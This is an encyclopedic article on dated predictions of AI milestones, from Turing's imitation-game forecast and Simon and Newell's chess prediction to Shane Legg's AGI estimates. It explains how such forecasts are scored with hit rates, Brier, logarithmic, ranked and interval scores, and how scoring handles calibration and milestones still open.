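# Dated Predictions of AI Milestones: How They Are Scored and What They Do

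## What counts as a dated AI milestone prediction?

A dated prediction of an AI milestone is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone by, at, or not before a stated time. The milestone can be an achievement as narrow as winning a chess title or as broad as doing every job that people do, as long as someone could in principle check whether it has happened. Alan Turing made a dated prediction about his imitation game in 1950, shortly before the field got its name, and scientists, company founders, investors and paid forecasters have made dated predictions ever since.

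Many claims about the future of AI fall outside this definition. A claim with no date, for example, can be right or wrong, but it can't be shown to be late. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, count as a prediction anything that narrows what we expect of the future, including conditional scenarios, plans for building an AI and claims that nobody can build one. Of the 257 predictions in the database they used, only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

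### Milestone, date, confidence, test

A complete dated prediction includes a milestone, a date, a degree of confidence, and a test to determine whether the milestone has been reached. Most famous predictions lack at least one of these.

Small changes in how a milestone is defined can move its predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, discusses a large survey that asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median answer was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. It was 2116 for "full automation of labor", which also requires employers to put such machines to work. Predicted dates also differ for reasons other than definitions. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation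 and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Even the date in a prediction can be ambiguous. "Within ten years" needs a starting point, and "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Some forecasts also depend on a condition, such as the absence of a war or other catastrophe, and no longer apply if it isn't met.

Confidence is the part that older predictions most often omit. A forecaster who writes only that something "will" happen may be nearly certain or may just think it fairly likely, and a miss should count more against a forecaster who was nearly certain. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in forecasts of ten years or more and found few, partly because forecasters rarely quantified their confidence and often wrote too imprecisely for anyone to judge their forecasts.

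The test matters most at resolution, when somebody has to decide, under stated criteria, whether the event happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI usually means a system that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, which left no stated criteria for judging their claims. Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer their goals without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next.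 A forecaster who had chosen "80% on ARC-AGI-3" as the test would also have needed to specify the set-up.

### The common forms

The simplest dated prediction is a deadline, a claim that a milestone will arrive within a given number of years. The standard example comes from a 1958 paper in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A deadline prediction is wrong if the milestone arrives late or never. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also uses "no earlier than" dates, which are wrong only if the milestone arrives before the date, so they can be correct even if it never arrives.

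Other forecasters give the probability that a milestone will be reached by a certain date. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, told an interviewer that human-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. TIME reports that Legg had first made the 50% estimate much earlier. In a later interview he again gave 50% by 2028, this time for what he calls "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

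The milestone has changed its name over the years and perhaps its content, though it may still be roughly right to read this as one steady forecast. On the scale Legg now uses, as The Decoder explains it, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. The 2011 phrase, "human-level", could mean either. Legg also does not offer a single deciding test. When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what a machine would have to do to convince him, he answered, "There is no one thing that would do it."

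A full distribution assigns a probability to every possible date. Write F(t) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. A confident deadline means that F is close to 1 at the stated date, and a "not before" date means that F is close to 0 until then. Legg's interview answer gives three points on the curve. At the end of 2011 he also described a whole curve, a log-normal with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A log-normal curve describes a waiting time with a long tail of late arrivals. Its peak lies e^(μ−σ²) years after the start and its mean e^(μ+σ²/2) years after, so the mode and mean determine μ and σ once a starting year is chosen. Legg's curve reaches 90% in about 2036 if the wait is counted from 2011, or about 2038 if it is counted from 1999, when he began making the prediction. Both dates are more than a decade earlier than the 2050 in the interview. A reader who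 remembers only "2028" would therefore miss that Legg's two statements, made in the same year, imply quite different odds of a long delay.

The last type is the scenario, a sequence of dated events. In an older interview, which survives in a wiki copy, Fandom's *Scenario*, Legg predicted a boom in AI around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction, with machines passing human level in the mid-2020s "though many people won't accept that this has happened". Unusually, he was also predicting that people would dispute whether the forecast had come true. Each stage of a scenario can succeed or fail separately, which makes the scenario informative but hard to grade as a whole.

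Confusing one form of prediction with another produces bad verdicts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, has a page on Legg's 2011 estimate. The page, *Shane Legg*, gives the predicted arrival as 2018 and marks the case closed because that year passed without human-level AI. But Legg gave 2018 only a 10% chance, so his own figures made this outcome very likely. The page also prints a quotation that does not appear in the interview it cites, though part of it resembles the older one on the wiki.

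### Wrong on the date, right on the event

Simon delivered the chess prediction in 1957, in a lecture written with Newell for the Operations Research Society of America, and the text appeared in print the next year. He confirmed both dates in an email exchange with a computer scientist, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the original prediction, which gave a computer ten years to take the world chess title "unless the rules bar it from competition".

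The prediction often circulates in altered form. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, drops both the rider and Newell's name. A recollection on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* misdates the speech to 1956. Dropping the rider is the more serious change because it affects how the prediction is scored. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, but the title was not at stake, and no computer has ever held it. A strict reader could therefore say that the prediction without the rider has never come true. With the rider, the natural test is whether a computer could beat the best human player, which computers have been able to do since 1997.

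On that test the date was badly wrong. The ten years ran out in 1967, counting from the lecture, or 1968, counting from print, and the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level. The event took forty years, four times as long as Simon and Newell allowed. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon conceded in a 1994 interview that the chess prediction was off, but only by a factor of four. If he used that figure in 1994, he was making another forecast, and a very good one, because Deep Blue's victory was still three years away.

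The 1957 prediction missed its date but still deserves some credit for the event, because the claim that a machine could do this at all was contentious then. In a recollection on the chess wiki, one person describes laughing on hearing it "because I knew too much about chess". Laughing was justified if the objection was to the ten-year deadline, but not if it was to the idea itself. The credit should be modest, though. Without a deadline, the passage of time can only help a prediction, so nearly any claim that something will eventually happen looks sound or at least unrefuted.

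The lecture contained three more predictions for the same ten years, and their exact wording matters too. One said that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Another said that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. "Important" and "considerable" leave a grader wide discretion, and Simon told the audience that a competent judge already found the output of a composing program at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting. The third said that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", which is the full phrase as Gigerenzer and Goldstein give it. Conversable Economist's transcription cuts the phrase to "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction far weaker, because nearly any theory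 expressed in words would satisfy it.

### "Any work a man can do"

Simon also made a broader prediction, usually dated to 1965, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Its deadline is uncertain because sources give different dates for it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts from 1965 and sets the deadline at 1985, while *This week in The History of AI* places the sentence in *The New Science of Management Decision*, a 1960 book, which would make the deadline 1980.

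Langlois quotes a closely related prediction from an essay Simon published in 1960. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" we would have the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations", but added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". In his example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at sums but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation. Employers will then use computers for the sums, and the number of stenographers per thousand employees will rise, even though a machine could outpace every one of them. So a grader who refutes Simon by counting the people still at work in 1985 is testing a claim about employment that he did not make.

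The claim to judge is the one about capability, but its wording is vague. "Any work" might mean that for each occupation somebody could build some machine, at whatever cost, or that one general machine could do all of them. The machine might have to match an average worker or the best. Armstrong and Sotala advise graders to extract the most reasonable checkable version of a vague claim before asking whether it is true, and not to weaken or strengthen it to suit a side. A fair version might be that for every ordinary job there exists a machine able to do it acceptably. That was false in 1985, and so were the more demanding versions, so Simon missed his deadline. Nobody can say how late he was, because the wording doesn't specify what would fulfil the forecast. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* replies that general-purpose human-level AI remains unrealised, but that is a different milestone,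 and whether it has been reached has been disputed since September 2026. Langlois meets the same problem with Simon's forecast, also of 1960, that computers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. He writes that this had not happened by the end of the 1970s, and that whether it had happened by 2002 depended on what one counts as "duplicating".

### Accuracy and function

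So far we have considered only whether a prediction was accurate, but Armstrong and Sotala open their paper by asking what such predictions are for. To answer that, we need to know who was listening and what the speaker wanted them to believe or do, whereas accuracy depends on what happened afterwards.

Simon defended the 1957 predictions on the basis of both their accuracy and their purpose. In 1998 he told Rapaport that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the equivalent position, "for the same reasons". By Langlois's account, Simon held that everything except the chess prediction had come true. But he also told Rapaport to read the entire article to see why he and Newell had made the predictions. In it, Simon and Newell tell an audience of operations researchers that their mathematics works for well-structured problems, such as scheduling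 a factory, but fails for most of what executives decide. They then argue that heuristic programs, which search by rules of thumb, had begun to open up the rest. The four predictions come at the end of that argument and show how valuable Simon and Newell thought this young line of research was, to an audience who might take it up.

The prediction about "any work" served a different purpose. *The Shape of Automation*, the 1965 book usually given as its source, argued against the fear that machines would cause mass unemployment. When the economist Robert Heilbroner criticised the book, Simon replied in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical change, and that the "bogeyman of automation" was distracting people from poverty and nuclear weapons. In that context, the sweeping claim about machines works as a concession,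 because if people would keep their jobs even when machines could do everything, they had little to fear from machines that could do less. This explains why Simon would say something that now sounds so alarming when he was trying to calm his readers, though his prediction for 1985 was still wrong.

Legg also used his 2028 prediction to see how people reacted, which it could help him do whether or not the date was right. He told TIME that he would often talk about how soon AGI might arrive because many people found the idea "completely bonkers" and he valued those who could think comfortably beyond the current state of the art.

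## How is a prediction turned into a score?

A grader scores a prediction by comparing it with what happened and expressing the result as a number. The simplest method requires only a milestone, a deadline and an outcome, so it can be used even for the predictions of 1957. The most demanding method requires a probability for every possible date, which few people who make predictions about AI have given.

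### Hits, grades and partial credit

Under the hit-or-miss method, a prediction scores 1 if the event happened as stated by the deadline and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's track record is H/n, the number of hits divided by the number of predictions graded. Forecasters can get a high hit rate by predicting things that are almost certain, because a correct safe prediction scores the same as a correct daring one.

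Hit-or-miss scoring also ignores confidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that an AI system will reach a milestone by a given deadline at 90%, another puts it at 40%, and the deadline passes without the milestone being reached. A grader can count each forecast as a hit if the outcome the forecaster thought more likely happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the zero-one score. The first forecaster gets 0 and the second gets 1, the same score that a forecast of 1% would have received.

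Many predictions come partly true, and a graded truth scale gives them partial credit. The grader might rate each prediction as true, mostly true, unclear, mostly false or false, assign these grades the values 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0, and take the average. The grades have a natural order, but the spacing between their values is arbitrary. Such scales also tend to favour vague wording, because a grader can seldom call a vague prediction plainly false.

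Partial credit is the simplest scale of this kind, with a single middle grade. If H of n predictions are hits, P are partly right and each partial counts as w of a hit, the score is (H + wP)/n. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Through the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. If partials earn nothing, the score is 33/69, or 48%. With half credit it is 39.5/69, or 57%, and with full credit it is 46/69, or 67%.

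The weight w also affects how much the forecasters' record seems to have worsened. Of the ten predictions from the 2025 edition, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. Adding them lowered the strict hit rate from 53% to 48%, but the half-credit rate only from 59% to 57%.

Partials also depend heavily on the grader's judgment. The State of AI Report awards one when a prediction pointed the right way but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or involved a different company. The report grades its own predictions, publishes a reason with each verdict and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion. Its definition of a partial doesn't mention the right event happening in the wrong year. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and a year later it marked this a miss,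 though it later came true. The report defends its strict deadlines on the ground that a forecast has to be capable of being wrong about timing. That is reasonable for one-year forecasts, but a record can then contain many misses and still describe the direction of events well. A grader can also change the total by splitting compound predictions into parts, which matters a good deal for Ray Kurzweil's record.

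### Scoring a probability

The obvious way to score a probability forecast is by the probability it gave to whatever happened, but this rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a large forecasting platform, illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% will average 0.72, but one who says 5% will average 0.80, and one who says 0% will do better still.

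A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement makes their expected score worse. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. The Brier score is

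B = (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the example, the milestone did not arrive, so the 90% forecaster scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the 40% forecaster scores 0.4² = 0.16. If it had arrived, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36.

A little algebra shows why honesty pays. If the forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

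q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. The other term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event and remains even for a perfect forecast. Because of this uncertainty, one outcome establishes little, and it takes a series of forecasts to distinguish bad luck from bad judgment. If the chance really was 90%, the first forecaster had the better forecast, with an expected score of 0.09 against 0.34, and was unlucky.

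Brier scores from different sources may not be directly comparable, because conventions differ. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for every possible outcome, including "it does not happen", and put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Under their convention, a 90% forecast for an event that does not happen scores −1.62.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is

L = −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred),

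and lower is again better. The 90% forecaster gave the actual outcome 10%, and so scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The 40% forecaster gave it 60% and scores 0.51. The difference from the Brier score is greatest near certainty. A forecaster who said 99% would have scored 0.98 on the Brier scale and one who said 99.9% would have scored 0.998, nearly the same, because that scale stops at 1. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 6.9. If the event had happened, moving from 99% to 99.9% would have gained only 0.009. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm and accepts no probability on a yes-or-no question below 0.1% or above 99.9%, which keeps the penalty finite.

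The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose that nine of ten milestones arrive by their deadlines, and that one forecaster gave 99.9% to all ten while another gave 60% to all ten. The confident forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.18, but the worse average logarithmic score, 0.69 against 0.55, because of a single miss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they advise choosing the rule to suit the use. Someone who would be ruined by one confident mistake has reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

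The Brier and logarithmic rules both need a probability, so neither applies directly to a prediction that says only that something "will" happen. If a grader reads "will" as 100%, a miss gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and an infinite logarithmic score, which keeps the forecaster's average infinite no matter how many later predictions come true. Reading it as 80% avoids the infinite score, but the grader is then guessing at what the forecaster meant.

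### Scoring a date

A score for a single deadline takes no account of how late the milestone was. The 90% forecaster gets 0.81 whether it arrives a month after the deadline or never. To count lateness, a grader needs F(s), the forecaster's full distribution over dates. The continuous ranked probability score, or ranked score for short, is

CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds,

where t is the time when the milestone actually arrives, and 1{s ≥ t} equals 0 before t and 1 from then on. For each possible deadline s, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it have arrived by s?" The ranked score adds up these Brier scores over all deadlines. If s is in years, the result is in years too.

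Suppose the milestone in the example arrives two years after the deadline, and a third forecaster had predicted that it would arrive exactly on the deadline. That forecaster's F is 0 before the deadline and 1 after it. The forecast matches reality before the deadline, when the milestone hasn't arrived, and after the actual arrival date, when it has. In the two years between, forecast and reality differ by 1, so the integral is 1² × 2 = 2 years. The ranked score of a single-date forecast is therefore its error in years, as Gneiting and Raftery point out in more general terms. If we read Simon and Newell's chess prediction as naming 1967, its score is 30 years.

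This reading is slightly unfair to them, since "within ten years" allows for an early arrival, but the ranked score penalizes being two years early as much as being two years late. The score also measures error in years, so a two-year error counts the same on a three-year forecast as on a forty-year one. Simon's "factor of four" expresses the error as a ratio instead, as does the pace of progress that graders have calculated for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

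To give the original two forecasters a ranked score, we need their whole curves. Suppose that each had a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, placed so that 90% of one curve and 40% of the other lay before the deadline. The first curve then centres on a date about 2.6 years before the deadline, and the second on a date half a year after it. For a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that avoids the integral. With lower scores as better, it is

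CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (t − μ)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The 90% forecaster scores 3.45 years and the 40% forecaster 0.89 years.

Forecasters get the best ranked score by being as precise as their knowledge allows. If the milestone comes two years after the deadline, the single date scores 2 years, where lower is better. By the same formula, a bell curve centred on the deadline scores 1.2 years if its standard deviation is two years and 2.5 years if it is ten. If the milestone comes exactly on time, the single date scores 0, the narrower curve 0.47 and the wider curve 2.3.

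The logarithmic score also has a version for dates, −ln f(t), where f is the forecast's probability density and t is the time when the milestone arrives. The score depends only on the density at t, so it gives no credit for probability placed a month away. A forecast of a single date gets an infinitely bad score unless it is exactly right. To avoid such extremes, Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every forecast of a date or quantity.

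Some forecasters give a range instead of a curve. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score for this case. In the form used by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, a range from a to b that should contain the date with probability 1 − α scores

(α/2)(b − a) + the distance by which the date falls outside the range.

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each year of width adds 0.05 to the score and each year of error outside the range adds 1. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2034, a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032 scores 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, and a range from the end of 2026 to the end of 2046 scores 1.0. If the milestone had arrived in 2031, the narrow range would have had the better (lower) score, 0.2 compared with 1.0.

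### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and it differs from accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 milestones are reached by their deadlines. A forecaster who gives each milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 50 milestones a 90% chance, and 45 of them are reached. The same forecaster gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and five are reached. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.09, because they distinguish much better between milestones that will be reached and those that won't.

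Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness has no value alone, because a forecaster can be sharp and wrong. A calibrated forecaster can also score worse than a biased one. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products and five forecasters who predicted when each would fail. One forecaster knew only the overall distribution of product lifetimes and stated it correctly. Another had extra information about each product but consistently predicted failure too late. The calibrated forecaster had an average ranked score of 1.37 months, where lower is better, and the biased one scored 1.00 because its extra information more than made up for its poor calibration.

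In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) tried to measure how well calibrated people are about AI by asking readers roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the rest, readers gave a low and a high number and had to be 90% sure that the answer would lie between them. If the readers are well calibrated as a group, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain the right answer.

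A few months later, Carlini (2025) published the distribution of the responses. It was too early to grade any of them, but the ranges already showed that respondents were overconfident. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. At least half were therefore certain to be wrong, although each was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. Respondents could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0% to 100%".

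Carlini reports the same overconfidence across all the questions, so it is unlikely that generally calibrated people had just met one unusually divisive subject. The overconfidence affected both those who expected a lot from AI and those who expected little. Some respondents put the upper end of their programming range below 50%, a level that Carlini thought an existing model had probably passed before they answered. The respondents were self-selected readers of one website, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional forecasters.

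The survey doesn't yet show who was accurate, and a high rate of correct ranges wouldn't show it either. One respondent's range for the value of the leading AI laboratories ran from $2 billion to $20 trillion, which very likely contains the answer but is of little use. A respondent could get exactly 90% of ranges right by giving nine that are wide enough to include any plausible answer and a tenth that is sure to miss. The interval score prevents this by penalizing wide ranges.

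### Difficulty and baselines

A Brier score of 0.2 may be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. Even a perfect forecaster expects to score q(1 − q) on an event with probability q. This expected score is largest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at q = 0.99. Forecasters can therefore improve their average scores by choosing easier questions. *An IRT forecasting model* makes this objection to average Brier scores. It uses a method from educational testing to estimate the expertise of forecasters and the difficulty of events together, so that comparisons between forecasters allow for harder questions.

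The simplest remedy is to compare the score with a baseline, meaning the score of some crude strategy on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery describe a skill score that does this. For the Brier score, where perfection is 0, it comes to

skill = 1 − B/B₀,

where B₀ is the baseline's Brier score. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts no better than the baseline have a skill of 0.

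Metaculus used baselines to answer critics who had called its AI forecasts little better than chance. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, its users' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the skill was about 17%. A second forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records, scored 0.182, a skill of 27%. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the users' ranked score was 0.096 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. A forecast that treated all values in the permitted range as equally likely scored 0.172.

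In a simulation, Metaculus also found that a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same 64 forecasts would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad, though beating a baseline of 50% on every question doesn't prove they were good either, because that baseline is undemanding. If only one in five milestones on a list arrives by its deadline, someone who gives each a 20% chance will score 0.16 without knowing anything about any particular milestone. But nobody knows the right rate in advance, and a baseline calculated afterwards uses information that the forecasters lacked.

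The appropriate baseline for the State of AI Report is lower than a coin toss. The report says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a specific acquisition, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well but tell readers nothing. A 48% hit rate could be impressive on such questions, as the report says, but it gives no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can calculate how impressive the rate is.

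Another remedy is to compare forecasters with one another on the same question. The Metaculus "peer score" is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100 and with the sign set so that higher is better. If only the 90% and 40% forecasters took part, the first would receive −179 and the second +179. The differences between forecasters remain meaningful even when a hard question worsens everyone's raw score.

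Scores can be compared directly only if forecasters answered the same questions. ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI systems with people, ranks forecasters who answered different ones, so it adjusts for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the method. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. For questions generated from databases, it fits a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each question and each forecaster. The adjustment reduces both the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one.

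The adjustment can leave forecasters compared only indirectly. In results from October 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. But the superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024 and shared none with GPT-4.5, so the two could be compared only through other models that had answered some of the same questions as each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also objects to this indirect comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound, and Bastani and colleagues list it among their study's limitations.

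Most readers find even a well-adjusted Brier score hard to interpret, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposes a "Brier Index". Epoch AI describes 100% on this scale as perfect, 50% as an uninformed guess and 0% as as wrong as possible. The formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, has these properties. The index is easier to read, but someone still has to decide whether the questions were hard.

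### Milestones that are still open

Predictions about AI often have distant deadlines, and graders rarely want to wait for all of them to pass. Grading early creates a bias, because a prediction that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2030 but can't fail until 2040. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that the answer is no.

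Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect. In a simulation of 100,000 events, a forecaster who knew every true probability still appeared to give probabilities that were too low unless grading waited until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 resolved events. Including the 35 events whose deadlines were later than the date of the analysis raised the apparent frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

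Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. Otherwise, a grader who counts the AI milestones that arrived early, but not those that were due by now and haven't arrived, will make any group of forecasters look too cautious. The rule can still seem wasteful, even perverse, when it excludes a milestone that arrived four years early.

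Some questions can resolve as yes at any time but as no only at the deadline, and forecasters can exploit this asymmetry while a question is open. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. If the platform averaged each forecaster's score only until the question resolved, people would gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole scheduled life of the question and counts the score as zero for any time after an early resolution.

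With a full curve over dates, a grader needn't discard anything. Let τ be the time of grading. Taggart and colleagues stop the ranked score there:

CRPS up to τ = ∫ from 0 to τ of (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds.

If the milestone is still open, the second term is 0 and the score is the integral of F(s)² up to τ. The logarithmic score is −ln f(t) if the milestone has arrived and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it has not. In the running example, the logarithmic scores at the deadline are 2.30 for the 90% forecaster and 0.51 for the 40% forecaster, as before. If the milestone still has not arrived a year later, they rise to 3.29 and 0.91. A single-date forecast scores 0 on the ranked scale until its date, then gains one year of error for each year without the milestone.

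Grading only the predictions whose events have already happened can favour forecasters who predict too early. Taggart and colleagues showed this in a simulation of product failures. They graded their forecasters after four months, using only the 21% of products that had failed by then. A forecaster who consistently predicted failure too early came first, with a score of 0.24 months (lower is better), ahead of one who used the same information perfectly and scored 0.32. When they graded at six months with the corrected formula and included the products still working, the perfect forecaster came first, with 0.23 against 0.28. Counting only the AI milestones already reached would likewise favour the forecasters with the shortest timelines.

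Taggart and colleagues prove that a grader can fairly score a forecast's median and other percentiles while some events are still open, but not its mean date, because the mean depends on the part of the probability distribution that covers dates still to come. No rule can fairly score the most likely date, or mode, even when every outcome is known. Shane Legg's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are therefore easier to grade than his mode and mean, which a grader can use only after reconstructing his whole distribution.

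The time of grading also matters. Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend this approach to cases where observation ends at a random time, and find that some common workarounds can rank a worse forecast above a perfect one. Their own method requires the end of observation to be independent of when the event happens, given what the forecasters knew. A grader who fixes the date years ahead meets this condition, but one who decides to publish a scorecard because a famous milestone has just been reached violates it.

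## Have the predictions about the Turing Test come true?

Turing's 1950 prediction is easier to check than the ones Simon and Newell made a few years later, because it contains a number that an experiment can measure. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an imitation game that most people now call the Turing Test. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, then has to say which is which. The computer tries to cause a mistake, and the person tries to help the interrogator.

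### Turing's two forecasts

Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes of questioning. The computer therefore has to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Fooling a few gullible judges isn't enough, because the forecast is about an average interrogator. But Turing predicted only that such programs would be possible, so one program that reliably reaches 30% makes the forecast true, however many others fail.

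Turing also predicted that a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would be enough. By his definition, that means 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model that has since done well at the game, has 405 billion parameters, so it would need about 400 times Turing's figure even if each parameter took up only one bit. A very strict grader could conclude that the forecast still hasn't come true. But the size was Turing's guess about how the milestone would be reached, not part of the milestone itself, so it seems fairer to treat it as a separate mistake.

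Two years later, Turing gave a much longer estimate in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This is a "no earlier than 2052" prediction.

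The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. She is right about the test, but Turing did expect a machine to reach the 30% line by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* draws the same distinction. The length of the conversation and the percentage of correct identifications can vary between versions of the test, and Turing fixed them only for his forecast.

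Turing never set a pass mark for the test itself, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three that people have used. Some use the 70% figure from his forecast. Others pass a machine if interrogators do no better than chance, picking it as the human about as often as they pick the real person, or more often. The third comes from the parlour game Turing used to introduce his test, in which an interrogator has to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one. Turing asked whether interrogators would go wrong "as often" with a computer as with the man. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, takes this comparison to be the scoring rule.

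### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at a competition marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing Test. They were relying on the 30% figure from Turing's forecast, so at most they had shown that the forecast came true fourteen years late.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Goostman trial was very small and gave no strong grounds for thinking that an average interrogator would do as badly as its judges. A program that fools only one interrogator in five will still fool ten or more of a panel of thirty about 6% of the time, so a long enough run of contests will produce such a result by luck. In 1991 a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges in another contest, so anyone who accepts the Goostman result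 should presumably also accept that Turing's forecast came true nine years early.

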